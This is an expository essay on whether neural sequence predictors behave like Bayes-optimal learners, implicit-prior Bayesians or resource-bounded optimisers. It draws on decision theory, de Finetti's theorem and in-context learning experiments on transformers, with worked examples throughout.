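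A defender of the first view could reply that these networks just need better training. In one run with ordinary numbers, a network made no progress on rotations for 80,000 steps and then learned them suddenly, so a long plateau can end. Dalal and colleagues do not prove that the networks cannot represent the solution, so either realizability or convergence may have failed. But they do show that making the networks larger and training them longer does not always shrink the gap.

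### What a distance leaves out

To measure the gap, we need to know the optimum. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which averages over every program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly, so they compared the networks with a loose upper bound on its loss. All the networks beat the bound, and larger ones generally did better, but we can't tell from this how far any of them was from the optimum. We can't measure the gap for natural text either, because we don't know the optimum there.

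Even when we know the optimum, a learner's distance from it doesn't show the direction of its errors. After three heads and a tail, the optimal forecast for heads is 2/3. A learner that forecasts 0.75 has an expected excess loss of about 0.017 nats, and so does one that forecasts 0.576. The first relies too much on the observed flips and the second too little, so they would make opposite mistakes after many other sequences.

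The natural reply is to measure the errors separately in each context. Feder and Urbanke did this for symbols appearing for the first time in a sequence, before the network has seen what follows them. In the family with hidden preferences, the exact predictor can still make an informed forecast, because what follows other symbols reveals the preferences. The eight-layer transformers were within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor in every case tested, while a simpler predictor that only counted symbols was 0.211 bits worse than the exact one in one of those cases. In a family without shared preferences, the exact predictor treats all symbols as equally likely, and a transformer did almost the same. Here the first view correctly predicted both when the networks would generalise and when they would not.

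However, measuring the error in every context quickly becomes impractical. In an episode of 20 coin flips, a learner that uses only the counts of heads and tails makes forecasts in 210 different situations. If it has not fully learned to ignore the order of the flips, as Mikulik and colleagues suspect of their networks' internal states, there may be more than a million. We can also describe any predictor as the optimum plus a complete list of its errors, so the first view is informative only if the errors are small or follow a simpler pattern than the forecasts themselves.

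The networks that failed on rotations made large errors, but the errors seem to follow a simple pattern. These networks learned that no output can occur twice and divided the probability among the unused outputs. A Bayesian predictor would do the same if its prior treated all one-to-one mappings, including rotations, as equally likely. After three examples of a rotation, this predictor would give each of the 13 remaining outputs a probability of 1/13, whereas the optimal predictor gives more than 99% to one of them.

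If half of the test sequences are rotations, as in training, this alternative predictor has an average entropy error of about 1.3 bits with 16 symbols, 1.8 with 32 and 2.3 with 64, close to the 1.28, 1.84 and 2.30 that Dalal and colleagues measured. The match is less close with 8 symbols (0.74 against a measured 0.63), and similar averages do not prove that the forecasts agree in every context. Still, changing the prior accounts for most of the gap in these networks and predicts that the errors will occur mainly on rotations.

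## Second view: the learner is optimal for a different prior

The networks that failed on rotations behaved much like exact Bayesian predictors whose prior gave rotations no extra weight. On the second view, many suboptimal networks are similarly optimal for implicit priors that differ from our task distribution. If we knew a network's implicit prior, we could calculate its forecasts even for untested inputs.

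### The complete class theorem

The general argument for this view comes from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s. Wald compared decision rules on each possible task separately, without averaging over a prior. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

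Suppose a machine holds only coins of bias 0.3 and 0.7, and a learner must forecast a single flip. A forecast of 0.8 for heads is inadmissible, because 0.7 has a lower expected loss for both coins. Every forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 is admissible, since moving it towards one coin's bias makes it worse for the other. If the machine holds equal numbers of each coin, the best forecast is 0.5, and a learner that forecasts 0.6 is suboptimal. But 0.6 would be the best forecast if three quarters of the coins had bias 0.7, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

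Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that the theorem holds whenever there are finitely many tasks and all losses are finite. The proof represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses on the different tasks. These points form a convex set, because a statistician can choose between two rules at random. An admissible rule lies on the edge of the set where no loss can fall without another rising. A line, or a plane if there are more than two tasks, touches the set at that point without cutting through it. Its slope gives a weight for each task, and the admissible rule has the lowest weighted loss of all the rules. The weights, rescaled to add up to one, are a prior.

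When the set of possible tasks is infinite, Wald's theorems need what *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) calls "strong assumptions regarding compactness and continuity". Some familiar problems violate them. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity n times, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The average of the measurements is an admissible estimate under squared error, but no prior with finite total weight gives exactly that estimate. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance K gives the average multiplied by nK/(nK+1), which approaches the average as K grows. The average is therefore a limit of Bayes rules, and Duanmu and Roy list conditions under which every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or such a limit. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves a related theorem for forecasts of normally distributed data under KL loss. The theorem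 allows priors with infinite total weight, such as the uniform prior over the whole number line.

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) proves a version for sequence prediction under log loss that needs no conditions on the set of possible sources. For any such set and any predictor, there is a mixture of sources from the set whose total expected loss after n symbols exceeds the predictor's by at most about 8 log n, whichever source in the set produced the data. This excess shrinks to zero per symbol, so in the long run no predictor has an advantage per symbol over the best mixtures.

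### Dominated networks

These theorems would support the second view directly if trained networks were always admissible, but a network can be dominated. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, call mixtures "essentially the optimal choice" under log loss, and report that no other learner can improve on a mixture with an almost uniform prior for most of the possible sources. A standard inequality for KL divergence shows how a mixture can improve on a predictor that is not one. Let ρ be a predictor and ξ* the mixture of tasks with the smallest KL(ξ*‖ρ). Then for every task τ,

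KL(τ‖ρ) ≥ KL(τ‖ξ*) + KL(ξ*‖ρ).

The left side is the predictor's excess loss relative to someone who knows the task, and the first term on the right is the same quantity for the mixture. If ρ is not a mixture, the last term is positive, so ξ* does better than ρ on every task.

No prior over coins leads to the forecasts of the learner that remembers one flip. Over three flips, a Bayesian predictor whose prior gives equal weight to biases of 0.238 and 0.762 has an expected loss 0.027 nats lower than the learner's, whatever the actual coin's bias. The learner is therefore suboptimal for every prior over coins.

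If realizability and convergence approximately hold, training should work against domination. A dominated predictor could have lower loss on some tasks without doing worse on any other, and training reduces loss, so a network with enough capacity and training should end up nearly admissible. The one-flip learner, however, stays dominated because its memory cannot hold the counts it needs.

Ryabko also shows that the advantage of mixtures depends on realizability. If the data may come from outside the set, then in some cases a predictor exists that does as well in the long run as the best member of the set, while every Bayesian mixture of the members still has a higher loss per symbol. A learner could do better in these cases by not being Bayesian over those hypotheses.

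### When the claim is empty

We could make the second view work for the one-flip learner by adding hypotheses. The learner is exactly optimal for a Markov chain that repeats its last outcome with probability 2/3. If we count Markov chains as tasks, the learner is therefore optimal for a prior that puts all its weight on that chain.

Every predictor is optimal for some prior. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible sequence, so it is a probability distribution over sequences. As Ryabko puts it, predictors and data sources are "objects of the same kind". If a prior puts all its weight on the predictor's own distribution, the predictor is optimal for that prior, however bad its forecasts are on real data. For example, a network that always forecasts tails after the word "Tuesday" is optimal for a world in which tails always follows "Tuesday". Such a prior only restates the forecasts,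 so it doesn't help us predict what the predictor will do on inputs we haven't tried.

The view becomes testable if we restrict the hypotheses and priors before looking at the forecasts. Suppose we allow only coins, and only priors that act like adding equal numbers of imaginary heads and tails to the observed flips. Laplace's formula adds one of each. If a learner gives heads a probability of 3/5 after three heads and a tail, it must be adding three of each, since (3+3)/(4+6) = 3/5. This one measurement fixes all its other forecasts. After ten heads in a row, for example, it should give the next head a probability of 13/16, whereas Laplace's formula gives 11/12. If it gives any other number, its prior is outside the family we allowed, or it has no prior over coins at all.

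### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti's theorem gives a restriction that doesn't require us to guess the shape of the prior. If a predictor's probabilities for infinite sequences of heads and tails are exchangeable, there is exactly one prior π over the bias θ such that every sequence with h heads in n flips has probability

∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dπ(θ).

The probability of k heads in a row is then the average of θ^k under the prior, and these averages for all k together determine the prior.

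We can check exchangeability from the forecasts alone. The forecasts must depend only on the counts so far, and after any history they must give heads-then-tails the same probability as tails-then-heads. After a single head, Laplace's formula gives 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 for heads-then-tails and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for tails-then-heads. The one-flip learner fails, because it gives heads-heads-tails twice the probability of heads-tails-heads. We can therefore refute the claim that a learner has a prior over coins without knowing which prior is meant.

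The theorem requires infinite sequences. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and we draw both without replacement, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But every mixture of coins assigns some probability to two draws of the same colour, which cannot happen here. Trained networks process sequences of limited length, so the theorem applies to them only approximately, and the approximation improves as sequences get longer.

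Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a similar theorem for Markov chains. It applies if the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each transition between symbols occurs, and if every symbol keeps recurring. The predictor then behaves as if the sequence came from a Markov chain whose table of transition probabilities was drawn from a prior. The one-flip learner meets these weaker conditions. Its implicit prior puts all its probability on a single table, so no sequence of flips would change its rule.

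### A network optimal for tasks it never saw

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a case where the second view describes a network better than the optimum for its training distribution does. In their experiments, a task is a list w of eight hidden weights. Each example consists of eight random inputs x and an output

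y = w·x + noise,

where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the earlier examples and the current inputs.

They first drew M tasks from a normal distribution and then trained only on those M. Inputs and noise were new in every sequence, but the tasks came from the same fixed list. Two Bayesian predictors are natural comparisons. The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the M training tasks. It estimates the weights as an average of those tasks,

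ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

so tasks that fit the examples better count for more. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor's prior is the whole normal distribution from which the training tasks came. Its estimate is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs seen so far, y the list of outputs, and I the identity matrix. Ridge regression is a least-squares fit that shrinks the weights towards zero.

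Suppose a task has one weight, the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = −0.5, and a new task has w = 0.5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the memorising predictor estimates w as 0.73 and the generalising predictor estimates it as 0.40. After 16 such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. The generalising predictor's estimate is close to the true value, but the memorising predictor considers only the two training weights, so its estimate has converged to the nearer one.

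With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it increasingly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks, and with enough of them its predictions agreed with those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss than ridge regression.

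A shortage of examples from each task is an unlikely explanation. In the basic set-up, a network with 2¹⁵ training tasks saw each one nearly 4,000 times. Raventós and colleagues also trained smaller networks, which have a lower threshold, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. (Why training should favour the predictor with the higher loss is a question for the third view.)

They call this behaviour non-Bayesian because no Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior would behave this way. On the second view, the network is Bayesian with a wider prior. The two descriptions agree about the predictions, but the second is more than a relabelling, because the wider prior was the known source of the training tasks and was not fitted to the network's behaviour. It also correctly predicted what the network would do on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a network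 trained on 2¹⁵ tasks did as well as ridge regression. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, networks past the threshold approached the optimal predictor for that distribution instead of applying ridge regression to everything.

This view explains the network's behaviour less well between 2⁶ tasks and the threshold, where the network matches neither predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network stores the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising prior with a normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this smoothed predictor. Some other prior might fit, but choosing one after seeing the results would give much weaker evidence for the view than predicting it in advance.

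### Why matching predictions is not enough

Raventós and colleagues compared single predicted values, and quite different beliefs can lead to the same value. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and one observation, where both inputs and the output are 1. The observation shows only that the weights add up to about 1. With a normal prior, the posterior is one elongated cloud centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight is probably close to zero but may be large. The posterior then has two separate clusters, one for each weight that could account for the output, but its average is also (0.5, 0.5).

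Now suppose the next inputs are 1 and −1. Both posteriors predict an average output of 0, so comparing average predictions would show no difference. But values near 0 are the most likely under the normal prior, while under the spike-and-slab prior the output is probably near 1 or −1.

Comparing full forecasts would separate these two posteriors, but other posteriors can differ and still give the same forecast. For coins, the forecast of the next flip depends only on the average bias under the posterior. The posterior's spread affects only how much the forecast changes after further flips. Before any flips, a learner that is certain the coin is fair and one that uses Laplace's formula both give heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, the first still gives 1/2, but the second gives 2/3.

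### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

Aswadi and colleagues therefore use a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced, to estimate a network's implicit prior from long sequences that the network generates. It has four steps:

1. Start from an empty prompt to recover the prior, or from a given sequence to recover the posterior after that sequence.
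2. Draw the next symbol at random from the network's forecast, add it to the sequence, and repeat several hundred times.
3. Estimate the hidden task from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the proportion of heads.
4. Repeat the whole process many times. The spread of the estimates approximates the implicit prior or posterior.

The method works for coins because of de Finetti's theorem. If a predictor's forecasts are those of a mixture of coins, sequences sampled from them have the same statistics as flips of a coin drawn from the prior. Each generated flip affects the later forecasts, so a run that starts with several heads will tend to produce more heads. Under Laplace's formula, the proportion of heads settles at a different value in each run, and over many runs those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the biases in the machine.

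In practice, the sequences must be finite. Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on coins of every bias and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. At that length, chance alone can shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. The estimated distribution was close to the uniform prior when the prompt was empty. When the prompt had 5 heads in 32 flips, it was close to the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18.

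The same procedure underlies martingale posteriors, which Fong, Holmes and Walker introduced for general statistical use in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021). *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) explains that this approach treats inference as filling in the unobserved part of the population. A statistician chooses a forecasting rule, generates the missing data from it many times, and sees how much the quantity of interest varies. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls the result "prior-free" because nobody has to write down a prior. Aswadi and colleagues apply the procedure to a trained forecasting rule to find out which prior it implies.

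### Results on urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on three families of tasks: urns with balls of 12 colours, regression with eight weights, and Markov chains with ten states. Each network trained on a limited number of tasks, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Because the method draws samples, the regression networks had to output a probability distribution, so they divided the possible outputs into 256 intervals. During generation, the inputs came from the usual normal distribution and the network supplied only the outputs. They then estimated the weights with a least-squares fit to the completed sequence.

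With few training tasks (eight for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the recovered priors matched the list of training tasks. After prompts from those tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising predictor's. The match was looser for Markov chains, perhaps because each task has 90 free parameters and the network was small. As the number of training tasks grew, the posteriors in all three families moved towards the generalising predictor's. With an intermediate number of tasks, the posteriors first approached the generalising predictor's during training, then moved back towards the memorising predictor's.

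Other researchers had already found both patterns by comparing predictions, so these results mainly confirm that the patterns also hold for implicit beliefs about the task. For urns, though, the recovered posteriors on prompts of 16 draws moved from the memorising to the generalising predictor as tasks were added, while a comparison of forecasts on the same prompts showed no transition. Aswadi and colleagues trained only one network for each number of tasks, so the results don't show how much implicit priors vary between training runs.

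The most important exception occurred when the regression network trained on eight tasks received a prompt of eight examples from a task it had not been trained on. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's. For urns and Markov chains, similar prompts gave posteriors close to the memorising predictor's.

### Two explanations for the mismatch

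Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and say they do not know which is right. The network's beliefs on such prompts may differ from those of both reference predictors. If so, the second view could still be correct, but neither reference predictor's prior would be the network's own. Alternatively, the network's forecasts may violate the conditions the method requires, in which case the estimates do not represent a posterior.

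The one-flip learner shows how the method can go wrong. In a long sequence generated by its rule, heads and tails are about equally common, so every run gives an estimate near 1/2. We would conclude from these estimates that the learner's prior puts all its weight on a fair coin. But a predictor with that prior would always forecast 1/2, whereas the learner forecasts 2/3 or 1/3. For the same reason, estimates that match a known prior don't show that a network has that prior unless the network's forecasts also match the ones that prior implies.

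Exact exchangeability would rule out this failure for urns and regression, but a trained network is unlikely to satisfy it. A weaker condition is also sufficient. The forecasts must form a martingale, meaning that the network's current forecast equals the average of its forecasts one step later. After one head, Laplace's formula gives 2/3. The next forecast will be 3/4 after another head and 1/2 after a tail, and the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. For the one-flip learner, the average is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the condition fails. Even weaker conditions allow the average to drift slightly if the drift fades quickly enough as the sequence grows. Nobody has yet worked out comparable weaker conditions for Markov chains.

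Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. The tests need so many generated sequences that results for TabPFN, a widely used prior-data fitted network, have been inconclusive for one of the weaker conditions. Other tests found that TabPFN violates the martingale condition, as language models do. In another study that Aswadi and colleagues cite, TabPFN also departed from one of the weaker conditions, but the uncertainty estimates generated from it were stable and about as accurate as they should be. The known conditions may therefore be stricter than the method needs. If so, we could not tell which explanation is right even if the regression network failed a test.

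## Third view: the learner is the best predictor its limits allow

The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks ended up close to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. The second view describes this outcome as a wider prior, but doesn't explain why training led to that prior. On the third view, a network predicts as well as its limited memory, computation and training allow. If we can specify these limits, we should be able to calculate the network's behaviour, including its errors, much as we calculate the Bayes-optimal predictor from the task distribution.

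### A price on memory

The view goes back to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s. Simon argued that people usually cannot find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Later theorists returned to the idea of an optimum, but defined it to include the time and effort that thinking takes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this approach in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A theorist describes the problem that people face, specifies which algorithms the mind could run and how much time and effort each takes, and works out which one best balances these demands against accuracy. The theorist then compares that algorithm's behaviour with what people do, and revises the assumed limits if the match is poor.

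In a simple formal version, the learner is the predictor q that minimises

(expected loss of q) + λ × (complexity of q),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ = 0 and no other restriction, this is the Bayes-optimal predictor. "Complexity" might mean the information a predictor stores, the length of its program or the number of steps it runs.

Suppose a learner forecasts 20 flips of a coin from the machine with every bias, and incurs a fixed penalty for each past flip it can remember. Remembering one flip lowers its expected prediction loss over the 20 flips by 1.08 nats. A second flip lowers it by another 0.55 nats, a third by 0.33 and a fourth by 0.21. If the penalty is 0.3 nats per flip, the best learner remembers three flips.

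The learner that remembers only one flip is the best possible when the penalty per unit of memory is between 0.55 and 1.08. This description would be empty if we could choose a new penalty for every experiment. But if the penalty stays the same and episodes grow to 100 flips, the best learner remembers between four and six flips, because each unit of memory is useful more often. We could test this prediction by retraining on the longer episodes.

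### A price on complexity in transformers

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, applied this kind of analysis to transformers. They used three families of tasks: urns with several types of ball, linear regression, and a classification problem in which the network sees labelled noisy items and must label another noisy copy of one of them. In that problem, the memorising predictor relies on the labels of the items in the training set, while the generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the input. They trained each network on a fixed list of 4 to 4,096 tasks.

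After a short initial period, the networks' forecasts mostly lay near one of these two predictors or between them. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore modelled a network's forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = p × (memorising forecast) + (1 − p) × (generalising forecast).

The weight p depends on the number of training steps N and the number of tasks D, but not on the input. Its log-odds are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 × [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β].

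The first term represents the evidence from training. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. For a perfect Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent 1 − α makes the term grow more slowly, to account for the fact that neural networks' loss typically falls along a power law with diminishing returns.

The second term is a prior that favours simpler predictors. To estimate the complexities K_M and K_G, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a computer program, together with any data it needs, compressed it with four standard methods, and took the smallest resulting size. Adding training tasks lengthens the memorising program, which must include a table of them all, but not the generalising program.

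Take the made-up values α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.05 and a complexity term of 10. The log-odds are then 0.05√N − 10. After 10,000 steps they are −5, so the memorising predictor has less than 1% of the weight. The two weights are equal after 40,000 steps, and after 90,000 the memorising predictor has more than 99%. If extra tasks double the complexity term, the weights become equal only after 160,000 steps, four times as long.

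This view accounts for transient generalisation, in which a network first does well on new tasks and later loses the ability as it memorises the training tasks. With few training tasks, memorising them adds little complexity and happens almost at once. With many, memorising adds a lot of complexity and reduces the loss only slightly, so the network may still be generalising when training ends. On this view, the networks of Raventós and colleagues stayed near ridge regression because the small reduction in loss from memorising did not outweigh the added complexity.

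### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 combinations of task family, task size, sequence length and network width. For each one, they fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, across 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, using 80% of the combinations of N and D and holding back the rest for checking. The formula's forecasts matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted memorisation much too early, and without β, it penalised complexity too heavily.

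The fitted complexity penalty, β, also changed in a sensible direction. Wider networks memorised more and had a lower β. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that increasing the size of a small network raised the number of tasks at which it switched to ridge regression, while stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered that number.

A further prediction concerns the time N* at which a network is equally close to both predictors. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

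N* = [complexity term / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The formula predicts that the time to memorisation grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, because adding tasks increases the complexity term and shrinks ΔL, and the exponent is greater than 1. The time grew this way in the urn experiment. Networks with up to 128 tasks needed no more than 100,000 training steps, but Wurgaft and colleagues ran the network with 512 tasks for 10 million. The last two networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than predicted.

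Some of the fit reflects choices made after seeing the results. Wurgaft and colleagues selected the two predictors because the networks already seemed to follow them, and the formula does not cover the beginning of training, when neither predictor fits. In three of the classification conditions, their complexity measure failed to explain why networks memorised small numbers of items so readily, so they multiplied the generalising program's size by five, which improved the fit. The held-back 20% came from the same grid of conditions, so it mainly tests interpolation. The comparison used sequences from the training tasks, so it does not show that the same weighted average describes forecasts on new tasks.

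### What happens with very long training

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about networks that train on many tasks for a very long time. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for up to 2 million steps. With few tasks, a network first approached ridge regression and later moved away. The turning point came later as tasks were added, by about 39% for each doubling. With more than about 1,000 tasks, there was no turning point before training ended. They took this break in the pattern as evidence that the networks with many tasks learn in a different way and are not just unfinished. (The slow growth of the turning point does not contradict the faster-than-linear prediction, which concerns the later moment when a network is equally close to both predictors.)

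Wurgaft and colleagues call their results a refutation. In their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge regression also kept falling, but the distance to the memorising predictor fell faster. Both distances can fall because a network makes some errors that are unrelated to either predictor, and these shrink during training. For example, if the two predictors are 1 unit apart, a network might go from 1.00 to 0.45 units from ridge regression and from 1.35 to 0.63 from the memorising predictor. It is closer to ridge regression than before, but it has also shifted towards memorisation. Wurgaft and colleagues think that with enough training the network would probably move away from ridge regression at every number of tasks they examined.

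Their measurements show that a network can approach ridge regression and still drift slowly towards memorisation, but not that every network would complete the change. Their regression problem had an eighth of the noise that Raventós and colleagues used, and far fewer tasks than the 16,000 or more at which that group's larger transformers switched to ridge regression. With a constant learning rate, their own networks often seemed to level off before reaching the memorising predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs, but small changes to the training schedule could undo the benefit. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training was finite and used a decaying learning rate, so both groups are extrapolating.

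### Measuring complexity inside the network

The length of a compressed program may be a poor measure of what is complex for a transformer. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead measured complexity in trained networks, using two-layer transformers on the same regression problem. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and two runs in between matched neither. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

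Their explanation uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Suppose a Bayesian started with a prior over all settings of a network's weights and updated it on n examples. For the region around one solution, minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight is, up to smaller terms and a constant shared by all solutions,

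n × (loss of the solution) + λ × ln n.

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the parameters that the solution effectively uses. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, λ is low. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore have more posterior weight at first, but a complex solution with a lower loss overtakes it when

(ln n)/n < (difference in loss)/(difference in λ).

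If the losses differ by 0.01 and the coefficients by 100, this happens after about 117,000 examples. If the coefficients differ by 200, it happens after about 248,000.

Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by measuring how much the loss rises at nearby settings of the weights. As they expected, memorising networks had higher values when trained on more tasks, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalisation began. This is useful evidence because they did not fit λ to the networks' forecasts. But λ can be measured only for an actual network, not for either ideal predictor. The estimates also stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks memorised only approximately. The account explains the order of events but not how many training steps they take.

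The formula also describes Bayesian inference over weights, whereas the networks learn through small adjustments to a single set of weights. Taken literally, it implies that networks always end up memorising, as Wurgaft and colleagues expect. But the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on many tasks never stopped behaving like ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, and they leave the question open.

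### Belief states and the limits of attention

With a known architecture, we can sometimes derive a network's limits from the calculations it is able to perform. Hidden Markov models are a convenient test. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random and affects which symbols appear. An optimal predictor needs the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is called the belief state. Write η for the current belief state, as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ for a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing symbol x. After x appears, the new belief state is

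η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these probabilities inside small transformers. For a model with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64 activations, the numbers it computes at each position, that closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

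For a second source, different belief states often give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) better than those between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented more about the future than it needed to forecast the next symbol. Shai and colleagues add that their theory mainly concerns optimal prediction, and that the effect of suboptimality on belief states needs further study.

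Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took up part of this question. The Bayesian update is recursive, since each belief state depends on the one before. An attention layer works on all positions in parallel, and adds up vectors from earlier positions with weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the recursive update with a sum in which each symbol makes its own correction:

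P(state now) + Σₛ [P(state now | symbol at position s) − P(state now)].

One of their settings shows the difference. There are three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The resulting state then produces its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

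Before any symbols, each state has probability 1/3. A single A raises the probability of the first state to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The effect of an old symbol shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, because 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. After two As, the constrained update gives

1/3 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747.

For the full update, the probability of the first state falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48 before the second symbol appears. The second A then raises it to

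(0.48 × 0.6) / (0.48 × 0.6 + 0.52 × 0.2) = 0.735.

The probabilities of the first state after various sequences are:

| Symbols seen | Full update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A repeated indefinitely | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| A, B | 0.316 | 0.347 |

Each repetition of a symbol changes the full posterior less, because earlier occurrences have already made that symbol more likely. The constrained update leaves out this effect and so overshoots.

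In one-layer transformers, the activations just after attention formed a fractal much like the one the constrained formula predicts, and unlike the optimal one. In the setting above, the attention weights also shrank by about the predicted factor of 0.55 per step. The rest of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then warped the fractal into nearly the optimal one. The limits of attention therefore affected the intermediate activations but had little effect on the final forecasts.

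The limits did affect the forecasts when the hidden state was likely to change. If it moves to each of the other states with probability above 1/3, evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later and for it two steps later. A single attention head, which computes one weighted sum, cannot alternate between positive and negative weights. Networks with one head represented these belief states poorly and made worse forecasts. Adding a second head, whose contributions pointed the opposite way, solved the problem. This supports the third view well, because both the failure and the remedy follow from the architecture and the source.

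The predicted fractal became less accurate outside a middle range of settings, and the vectors for symbols in the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not prove that their formula has the lowest loss of everything the network could compute. In the example, slightly smaller corrections would on average bring the sum closer to the full posterior, although later processing may make this unnecessary. Their formula is therefore better described as a calculation that fits the architecture than as a proven constrained optimum.

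### Limits that come from training

Later work suggests that architecture is often not the main limit. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a transformer with 2.68 million weights that tracked a hidden Markov model almost perfectly. At the sequence lengths used in training, the entropy of its forecasts differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. Another transformer with about 2.7 million weights, used for comparison with other architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger. We can't predict from the number of weights alone how close a network will come to the optimum.

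Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a limit that seems to come from training. They combined five independent hidden processes, each with three states, into a single stream of symbols. A joint belief state for all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate belief states need only 10 in total and lose no information when the processes are independent. The trained networks used about 11 dimensions.

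They then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded into more dimensions and recovered the missing information only later, and mainly when there was a lot of noise. Some networks were too narrow for all 242 dimensions, but networks with plenty of room gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the early simplification. It looks more like the preference for simple solutions that Wurgaft and colleagues assume.

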